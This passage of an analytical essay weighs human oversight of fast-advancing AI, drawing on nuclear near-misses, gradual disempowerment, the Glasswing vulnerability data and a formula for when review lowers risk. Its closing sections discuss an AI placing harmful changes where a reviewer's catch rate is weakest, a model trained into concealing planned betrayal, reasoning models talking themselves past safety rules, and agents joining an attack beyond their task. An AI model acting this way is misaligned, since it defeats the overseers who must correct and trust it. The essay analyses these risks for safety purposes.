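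People have also brought the world close to nuclear war without computers being involved. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US Navy ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the crew, out of contact with Moscow, did not know whether war had started. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo but changed his mind after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer. The submarine then surfaced. Other Soviet veterans dispute parts of this story, but if it is accurate, a tired and frightened captain nearly started a nuclear war.

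People sometimes make mistakes even when their computers are right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The missiles hit the airliner only about seven minutes after it took off, so the captain did not have time to reconsider. By contrast, President Kennedy had time to reject his first ideas during the Cuban missile crisis, which his advisers discussed in 43 hours of recorded meetings, by Payne's count.

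### Promises about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a nuclear launch requires deliberate human action.

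Russia did not make a matching promise when an American official called for one in 2024. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that would let a small crew order a retaliatory launch if an attack destroyed the country's leadership.

These promises are political statements or national policy, and no inspector checks whether anyone keeps them. The 2022 statement also covers the information that reaches a leader, so it could apply to AI that interprets satellite warnings. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so a president who approved a launch on the basis of a false AI assessment would still comply with it. By Cooper's account, the strike on Minab would have met that standard too, since people had the final say. None of the promises applies to a cyberattack on a data centre or the boarding of a ship, either of which could start a crisis in which a leader has to make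 a nuclear decision.

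## Why institutions adapt slowly and how people could lose influence

Leaders can have only minutes to judge a missile warning, an extreme case of too little time to decide. A rapid transition could also shorten the time for decisions that now take years, such as how to regulate a new industry or who may command robot soldiers. Elections, court cases and treaty talks would not speed up to match. This could lead to catastrophe even if every AI system followed instructions and nobody was trying to seize power.

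### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in about ten years. To illustrate, they replay the years after 1925 at ten times the speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb in early 1927. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

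If technology advanced ten times faster, people's thinking and learning would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their calculation uses the same equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI research, but for technology as a whole:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ as 0.75 and β as 2.4 from studies of the economy since 1930. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in the long run gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require ten times that rate. To reach that rate immediately, research effort would have to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Discoveries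 get harder as technology advances, so effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to hold that rate for ten years, which is a further 29-fold increase. Together, the two increases come to about 600-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. In their cautious case, AI first matches the combined output of human researchers, and developers then stop making training runs bigger. Better algorithms and more chips still increase the research AI can do about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over a decade. Under the equation, this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress.

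The argument is weakest on physical work such as drug trials, which don't end sooner because more AI systems are thinking about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, which is about right if thinking makes up 70% of research effort and extra thinking can partly compensate for a shortage of laboratories. If it can't, then by Amdahl's law a century of progress takes at least 20 years when a fifth of the work can't go faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in fields such as mathematics and computational biology could make up for slower ones, and that AI could design much better experiments. But Chan and colleagues think even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

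A century of change in a decade therefore looks more like an optimistic estimate of AI's effects than a central one. But institutions could fall behind even if change is slower than that. At four times the normal pace, a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would arrive after 32 years' worth of change.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

A common reply is that people should first build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and then ask it to solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems. For example, they see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably come late in the process.

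Some problems would arrive before the AI that could help solve them. For example, someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to fix such problems. Some chances to act also disappear early. Governments may negotiate a new treaty on outer space by about 2027. The last major one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so any rules the new one sets on asteroid mining could still apply when space industry is larger than industry on Earth.

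Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of controlling everything, so each could promise now to share if it won. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make such a promise and might have no reason to keep one it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making these commitments credible is very hard.

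Legislatures are already struggling to keep up with AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post from the think tank IFP, that the US government lacks the well-resourced institutions it would need to track the automation of AI R&D or coordinate a response. One bill they discuss, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers at AI companies. More than a year later it had not become law, and by then Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

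Early preparation can also be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments. This is a good reason to prepare in general ways, such as making it easier for officials to buy and use good AI tools, rather than writing detailed rules for technologies that may never exist.

### When attack outruns defence

Delay is most dangerous when a threat speeds up much more than the defence against it. Suppose a dangerous new virus appears every 20 months, and a vaccine takes two months to design and eight to test, manufacture and distribute. Each vaccine is ready well before the next virus appears. Now suppose AI makes designing both viruses and vaccines ten times faster. Vaccines arrive slightly sooner than before, after just over eight months, but a new virus appears every two months, so the world faces about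 four viruses at a time without a vaccine for any of them.

The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that models with advanced biological skills could come before adequate safeguards against misuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend setting up defences in advance that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for spotting new pathogens, and indoor far-ultraviolet lamps.

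Computer security is a useful test of whether defenders can keep up when defence needs little physical work. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at AI speed here, although slow human organisations might still hold defenders back.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The scheme, Project Glasswing, aimed to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an attack that would have let someone run a fake version of a bank's website. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

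Fixing flaws has proved much slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total of possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
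| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the reports that reached maintainers had led to a recorded fix, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The firm counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and 15 new fixes.

These figures probably make defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Many reports are also wrong. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything it had. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

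Even so, most of the delay comes from people. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, which it attributed to limited human capacity. Defence has kept up best where one organisation, such as a large company, owns the code and can pay people to repair it. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, and found 401 of the 433 itself.

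So far, attackers have exploited about the same share of flaws found with AI as of flaws in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year, attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the count, concluded that for now the best models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

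If attackers keep exploiting the same share of recorded software flaws, attacks will rise as the number of flaws grows. At 1.3%, they would exploit 650 of 50,000 flaws and 1,300 of 100,000. Recorded flaws were on course to double in 2026, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The evidence on whether exploitation has risen is mixed. In July, the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise. In October, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cited Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

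Attackers have also become faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Many of the flaws published this autumn have not been public for that long, so the share of them used in attacks may still rise. The average share is also a poor guide to the worst case, since a single flaw in software like wolfSSL could do more damage than hundreds of others.

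### Losing influence without losing a fight

Institutions that adapt slowly may still be trying to serve people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove much of their reason to do so.

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that these systems need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with them. This dependence has limited how badly any system can treat people, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

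AI could end institutions' dependence on people through a long series of ordinary decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry automates its benefits office to save money. A lonely person turns to an AI companion because it seems more patient than the neighbours. Each choice may be reasonable, and people could lose influence without anyone wanting that result.

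People could get richer while losing influence. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the US economy. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year because AI companies buy more and more from each other, while people's spending grows by 5%. After 20 years, people would be spending more than two and a half times as much as today, but their spending would make up only about 5% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would come if AI businesses then outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities.

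A loss of cultural influence may be the hardest to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise when they are losing economic or political power, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural change. However, almost any change in taste could then count as evidence for this argument. Kulveit and colleagues give the more concrete example of Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. People discussed Sydney so widely that it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now easily slip into the same behaviour. It did little harm, but it spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

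### How taxes could weaken democracy

The clearest feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* involves taxation. When companies replace workers with AI, wages shrink, so the government collects less tax from people and more from the companies that own or use AI. It then has less reason to pay for schools or worry about angry voters, and more reason to keep those companies happy. The companies use their money and influence to obtain rules that favour further automation, and more workers are replaced.

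People could lose influence over their government if AI companies replaced them as its main source of revenue. Suppose a government gets 85% of its revenue from people's work and spending and 15% from AI companies. If a tenth of its people stop working in protest, it loses about 8.5% of its revenue. If the two shares were reversed, the same protest would cost it 1.5%, while an AI company that paid a tenth of the AI sector's taxes could take away 8.5% by moving abroad. The government would be just as democratic on paper, but it would have more financial reason to listen to that one company than to millions of protesters.

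Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI companies and shared the money out, people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them. It could then threaten to cut off payments to anyone who opposed it. Redistribution would keep people fed only as long as the government remained willing to pay.

Historical evidence that people could lose influence when governments no longer need their labour comes mainly from states that live on oil money. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and both countries became democracies within about two generations. One exception to the pattern is Norway, which grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it was already a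 well-established democracy when it found oil. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed its people's labour.

### Ownership, votes and AI assistants

If people owned the AI companies, they would receive the profits and could decide how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people prosperous, but expect them to lose their say in how the economy runs, because owners who made decisions themselves would fall behind those who left decisions to AI. This seems too pessimistic if ownership is widespread, since companies would still have to produce what their owners wanted to buy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership is already much more unequal than income, and that people without capital would find it increasingly hard to catch up through work.

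Voters could also stop the process, or at least demand a share of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. But pensioners keep political influence without doing much paid work, because governments want their votes. Their position may be safer now than it would be in an automated economy, though, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had to protect voters when hardly any of them worked.

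Aligned AI assistants are perhaps the most promising answer. An assistant that served its user's interests could explain a new law, spot manipulation and help millions of people negotiate together. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped people with different political views find common ground. But aligning AI with individual users does not resolve conflicts between them. A company's AI can faithfully serve the company by helping it replace its staff, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly as its user asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, adds that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even if their work reflects human values less well.

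Because every step would be voluntary, people could choose differently at any of them. Countries have limited profitable practices before, including child labour. Whether they would do so here depends on whether enough of them noticed in time that people were losing influence, and on whether the countries that held back lost too much to those that didn't. In a rapid transition, they would have years at most to notice.

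*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is partly fair, because if AI badly damaged economies and governments, companies might lose the money, electricity or political support they need to keep improving it. But institutions might weaken slowly enough for progress to continue, and a crisis that stopped progress by wrecking institutions would itself be a disaster.

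### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against expecting any of this soon is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from organisations' slow adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

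Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people can control AI only by making it share human goals or by approving its every action. Engineers already limit what machines can do through restricted permissions, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and independent audits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of such supervision. If they are right, the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue in a new form.

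Events in 2026 support part of their case by showing a gap between what AI can do and what it changes. Mythos became able to find thousands of flaws almost overnight, but organisations needed months to check and repair them, and the wave of successful attacks that many people expected had not arrived by the summer. However, the slow adopters here were the defenders, so slow adoption does not always make people safer.

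The expectation of slow adoption has been less accurate inside AI companies, where the people who invent a tool can start using it the same day. In less than a year and a half, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it. If AI R&D speeds up before the rest of the economy does, society may have decades to adapt to today's models but not to their successors. The US military used AI to prepare thousands of targets in Iran after cutting the teams that guard against civilian harm, which is evidence against the idea that danger makes organisations cautious.

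The attack on Hugging Face provides mixed evidence. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards seem to work on current models, which supports the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the company had not used them in that test. The past year's evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs is also mixed. Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But when the reviewing began to slow the company down, it gave part of that job to Claude too.

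## Does human involvement reduce or increase the risk?

Anthropic gave Claude part of the reviewing, which people were doing too slowly. Some researchers think taking people out of the work is the wrong direction, and that people and AI would make faster and safer progress by working together. Others think people will soon have little to contribute, or that people are a large part of the danger.

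### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI specifically to do AI research with people. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and develop safety methods together, and both would become better researchers. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement, in contrast to self-improvement, which aims to remove people from the research as soon as possible.

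They argue from the history of AI that co-improvement would be faster. Big advances usually needed new data and new methods at the same time, such as the ImageNet picture collection and AlexNet, the neural network trained on it. Researchers went down many dead ends before each advance, so better research partners should bring the next one sooner. They also argue that co-improvement would be safer because people could steer the work at every step, whereas an AI improving itself might pursue a badly specified goal.

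Weston and Foerster ran no experiment, and the history they cite is weak support. The past breakthroughs came when only people could do the research, so the record does not compare joint research with AI working alone. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and accept that successful co-improvement would still end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. Long before then, by Amdahl's law, the human share of the work would limit its overall speed. The claim that joint research is faster can therefore hold only for a while. It could remain safer for longer, but companies would have to accept slower progress.

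Weston and Foerster also hope that more capable models will be safer. They say people can trick models into breaking their safety rules because the models don't understand what is happening. This argument seems less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents understood that the attack was outside their task. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, called co-improvement a sensible goal but wondered whether its supporters were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

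Weston later helped to test part of the idea. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to create tests for AI research agents and revise each test over ten rounds. One test required models to judge whether a scientist's reply had resolved a reviewer's criticism. A lower score means a harder test, which is what developers want.

| Help from people | Muse Spark's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
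|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

People also helped when another run stalled. After five rounds, Li and colleagues split the run into two copies and gave one of them three instructions about how to build the tasks. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the test from the copy that got the instructions and 88.1 on the test from the other copy.

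The results are suggestive but limited. Only one run was unaided, and it was on a different subject from the others. In a further test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed instructions lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Muse Spark also judged whether its own tests were valid. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. So far, people have made a large difference when they worked out in detail what the agent should do, and a small one when they only stated a goal.

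### Noticing failures and answering for them

People who take part in the work may notice failures that nobody predicted. Conitzer points out that leading models have failed in several new ways in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. For example, some reasoning models reason their way into ignoring their own safety rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot solve the problem of unpredicted failures, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so they cannot list everything the agents might do. Somebody has to judge what the agents do while the agents are working.

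A person overseeing an agent has to see how it works as well as what it produces. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a coding agent received human feedback only on its programs' visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. Different faults in a program can produce the same wrong output, so the feedback could not show the agent where the fault was.

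AI can criticise its own work too, but it may find different problems than a human would. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects. In one project, the human expert's main criticism was that the training data were small and poorly justified, while the agent said in its own review that its finding was close to true by definition. A company that relied on either review alone would have missed a problem.

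Human authority also matters because people can be held responsible for decisions, whether or not they catch any errors. Voters can dismiss a minister and a court can punish an executive, but neither can do this to a model. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. Responsibility gives people a reason to be careful, but only if they can change the outcome. Otherwise they take the blame for a decision the AI has in effect already made.

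### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI, and people using AI on the same tasks. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Here g is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

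When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

One team ran the same experiment on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI when the AI is right.

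Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that the average result for people with AI would beat about 36% of the results from the better of people alone and AI alone.

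AI agents searched for papers, read them and collected the data for the new analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and a model from another company checked further samples. The researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. But the result closely matches the 2024 one, which came from almost entirely different studies, so a serious mistake is less likely.

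People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling separate parts of a task. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 study, found that AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't.

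Researchers can easily give participants feedback in an experiment about hotel reviews, but someone who approves a new AI model may wait months to learn whether it was safe. If the mistake is severe enough, they may learn of it too late to make better decisions in the future.

These studies suggest that as AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will lower average accuracy in more of them. That is a good reason not to keep people in a process out of habit. But average accuracy weights all errors equally, and missing a catastrophe is much worse than misjudging a hotel review.

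### A simple model of review

A short formula shows when a reviewer makes things safer. Suppose that an AI's proposal is harmful with probability p, that the reviewer catches a share c of harmful proposals, and that the reviewer turns a good proposal into a harmful one with probability f. For example, an engineer might "correct" code that was already right. Then:

risk with review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

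The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Case | p | c | f | Risk without review | Risk with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone AI, attentive reviewer | 10% | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| Better AI, less attentive reviewer | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Better AI, reviewer who can only reject | 1% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.8% |

In the first case, the reviewer nearly halves the risk. In the second, the AI makes a tenth as many errors, and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them because of automation bias. The reviewer still spoils one good proposal in 100, and 99% of proposals are now good, so review nearly doubles the risk.

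Review lowers the risk only if c/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of proposals that are harmful, c is the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful proposal, and f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good one. The reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to catch a harmful proposal as to spoil a good one when p is 10%, and more than 99 times as likely when p is 1%. As a company's models improve and p falls, the company could therefore show truthfully that its reviewers were causing more harm than they prevented.

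The third case suggests that limiting the reviewer's powers is better than removing the reviewer. A reviewer who can reject a proposal or send it back, but cannot rewrite it, has far fewer chances to spoil it. Rejecting a good proposal usually causes delay and expense rather than harm, although delaying a vaccine or a repair to vulnerable software can be dangerous.

### Why the averages mislead

The formula treats c as a fixed number. That is reasonable if the AI makes honest mistakes, but the average catch rate for those may not hold for deliberate ones. Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes in the half of a program that she knows well and 10% in the other half. If mistakes occur evenly across the program, she catches 50% of them. But an AI that wanted a harmful change to get through would put it in the half she doesn't know, where she would catch only 10%. In the table's first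 case, the risk with review would then be 9.9% instead of 5.9%, hardly better than with no review.

Copies of the same model can also go wrong together. Suppose that 1,000 copies each propose one change, and each change has a 1% chance of being harmful. If the copies' errors are unrelated, about ten changes will be harmful, and people can repair them one at a time. If the copies share a flaw that makes them all err together, there is a 99% chance that none of the changes is harmful and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of harmful changes is ten in both cases, but a company is unlikely to have enough staff to repair 1,000 at once.

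A flaw shared by 1,000 copies of an AI could be easier to catch, since a reviewer has 1,000 chances to notice it and could then stop every copy. But those chances help little if the reviewer misses the flaw for the same reason every time.

The averages also don't show how severe each error is. Take 10,000 proposals in the table's second case. Without review, 100 are harmful. With review, 80 of those get through and the reviewer spoils 99 good ones, for a total of 179 errors. Suppose one of the original 100 would have caused an irreversible catastrophe, the reviewer is as likely to catch it as any other harmful proposal, and the spoiled proposals do only ordinary damage. Review then adds about 79 ordinary mistakes and has a one-in-five chance of preventing the catastrophe. Review is worthwhile if one catastrophe is worse than about 400 ordinary mistakes, which it surely is.

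Stanislav Petrov's value as a duty officer depended on one night in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false, rather than on how often he was right on an average shift. People can also get better at catching errors by learning from mistakes they recover from, but they can't learn from a mistake that leaves them unable to act.

### AI that people cannot follow

All of this assumes that a reviewer can understand the proposal. Conitzer doubts that this will last if recursive self-improvement takes off, and he describes three levels that AI might reach. At the first, AI is much stronger than today's and can easily hack systems and prove theorems, but it stays mostly in the digital world. At the second, it also runs factories and robots and perhaps sends out space probes, but it still reasons in terms people can understand. At the third, it thinks about the world in ways people cannot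 understand.

He compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The owner may sincerely want the dog's opinion, but a dog that has never been abroad cannot give a useful one. It can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first. Even after the move, it will understand little of what happened and nothing of the alternative.

Conitzer questions the argument that human intelligence is universal, so people can understand anything given enough time. He imagines an alien that can calculate the result of any experiment in mechanics but has so little feel for the subject that it never thinks of the wheel. Similarly, people might be able to check each of an AI's predictions without seeing what the predictions make possible.

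In this analogy, people could still contribute something, because they would know whether they were hungry, frightened or unhappy with their lives. But the dog's wishes count only because its owner cares about them. At the third level, people would inform the AI without controlling it, so the value of their involvement would depend entirely on the AI's goals. Conitzer does not claim that this level is likely, and he suspects that hardly anybody has thought carefully about which level to expect.

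Some researchers hope to solve the problem by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer thinks handing over all of it is a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research would itself be the last piece of alignment work people did. They would have to get that piece right without knowing which level they were preparing for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, however carefully people supervise it. Adler notes in his review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build one eventually, after learning how to direct its goals.

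*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers can test their methods of supervising AI only on systems too weak to kill everyone, yet those methods have to work the first time on systems strong enough to do so. People usually muddle through by trial and error, but according to the online answers that accompany the book, "early errors wouldn't leave survivors" in this case.

They also doubt that people could recognise a correct solution if an AI offered one. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they warn that developers might keep asking for new plans until they got one in which they could find no flaw, even though it might still be flawed. Suppose that 90 of every 100 plans are flawed and that developers spot 80% of the flawed ones. Then 18 flawed plans and ten sound ones pass, so an approved plan has a 64% chance of being flawed. If the developers spotted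 99%, the chance would fall to about 8%. The argument therefore depends on how well people can judge plans, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people are very bad at it.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a sharp line between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to survive. If abilities grow gradually, each generation can help people make the next one safer. He also objects to their comparison of AI training with evolution, which selected people for survival but produced people who like ice cream. Engineers can pause training, test a model and make changes, whereas nobody supervised evolution. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise criticises the assumption that AI is either too weak to help with alignment or too dangerous to trust.

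These objections are strong enough that supervision seems worth having. But a rapid transition weakens them even if abilities grow smoothly. If people need six months to learn how a model goes wrong and a new model arrives every month, they will understand the first model only when they have to decide whether to approve the seventh. The strength of the objections depends on the gap between the model people understand and the one they are approving, and speed widens that gap.

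### When people are the problem

Human involvement can increase or reduce the risk. In the review model, the AI is the source of harmful proposals and the person is the filter. People can also be the source, for example when a leader orders a coup or a company removes safeguards to beat a competitor. Removing people altogether would not solve this, because somebody has to choose the AI's goals before handing over control. Giving more people the power to refuse would help.

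People can also do harm by removing warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps telling its developers that it will betray them once it is more capable. The company assumes that the AI has read too many alarming stories and trains it to stop saying this, which in effect trains it to deceive the company. Google accidentally caused a mild version of this problem when it made Gemini mention its shortcuts less often.

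Yudkowsky and Soares also use the case of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible and said it would be safe because sensors were monitoring the hull. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* recounts that OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned in 2018 that monitoring was not enough and refused to authorise tests with people on board. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the hull, but nobody treated it as an emergency. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

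They take this as proof that warning signs are useless to people without a theory of what the signs mean. The case also shows that Lochridge understood the danger well enough to refuse, and that his employer could overrule him. AI developers understand much less about their systems than engineers do about hulls, so it might be harder to recognise the person whose warning about an AI system is right. If that person did speak up, they would still need the authority to stop the work.

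Approval from someone who cannot stop the work, or who does not understand it, may be worse than none, because other people may check less if they believe that somebody already has. In the formula, such a reviewer has a c close to zero. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if a company records only whether a reviewer accepted or rejected something, nobody can later tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp. A government or customer may then trust a system because a person signed off on it.

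### The jobs people could keep

People who argue about human involvement often have different jobs in mind. Co-improvement is about people who direct research, and the evidence from Li and colleagues supports it when those people give detailed directions. The team experiments are mostly about a person who makes the final decision after getting an AI's advice, and the results are good reason to expect that person to become less useful as AI improves. That is not a reason to stop people from dividing the work differently or rejecting what looks dangerous.

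Conitzer's third level and the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares both concern people who supervise an AI that already surpasses them. Neither shows that people are powerless before such an AI exists, when they can still decide whether to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on people to make that decision, since they want an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

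Deciding what counts as an improvement seems an especially important job for people to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that nearly all of them study systems in which a computer scores each improvement automatically while people audit the results and control deployment. The survey treats a system that rewrites its own definition of "better", with nobody reviewing the change, as the most consequential. People who give up writing code can still notice that a score is rising for the wrong reasons, but if they also give up deciding what the score should measure, they have no standard of their own to check the AI against.

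## Slowing down and checking from outside

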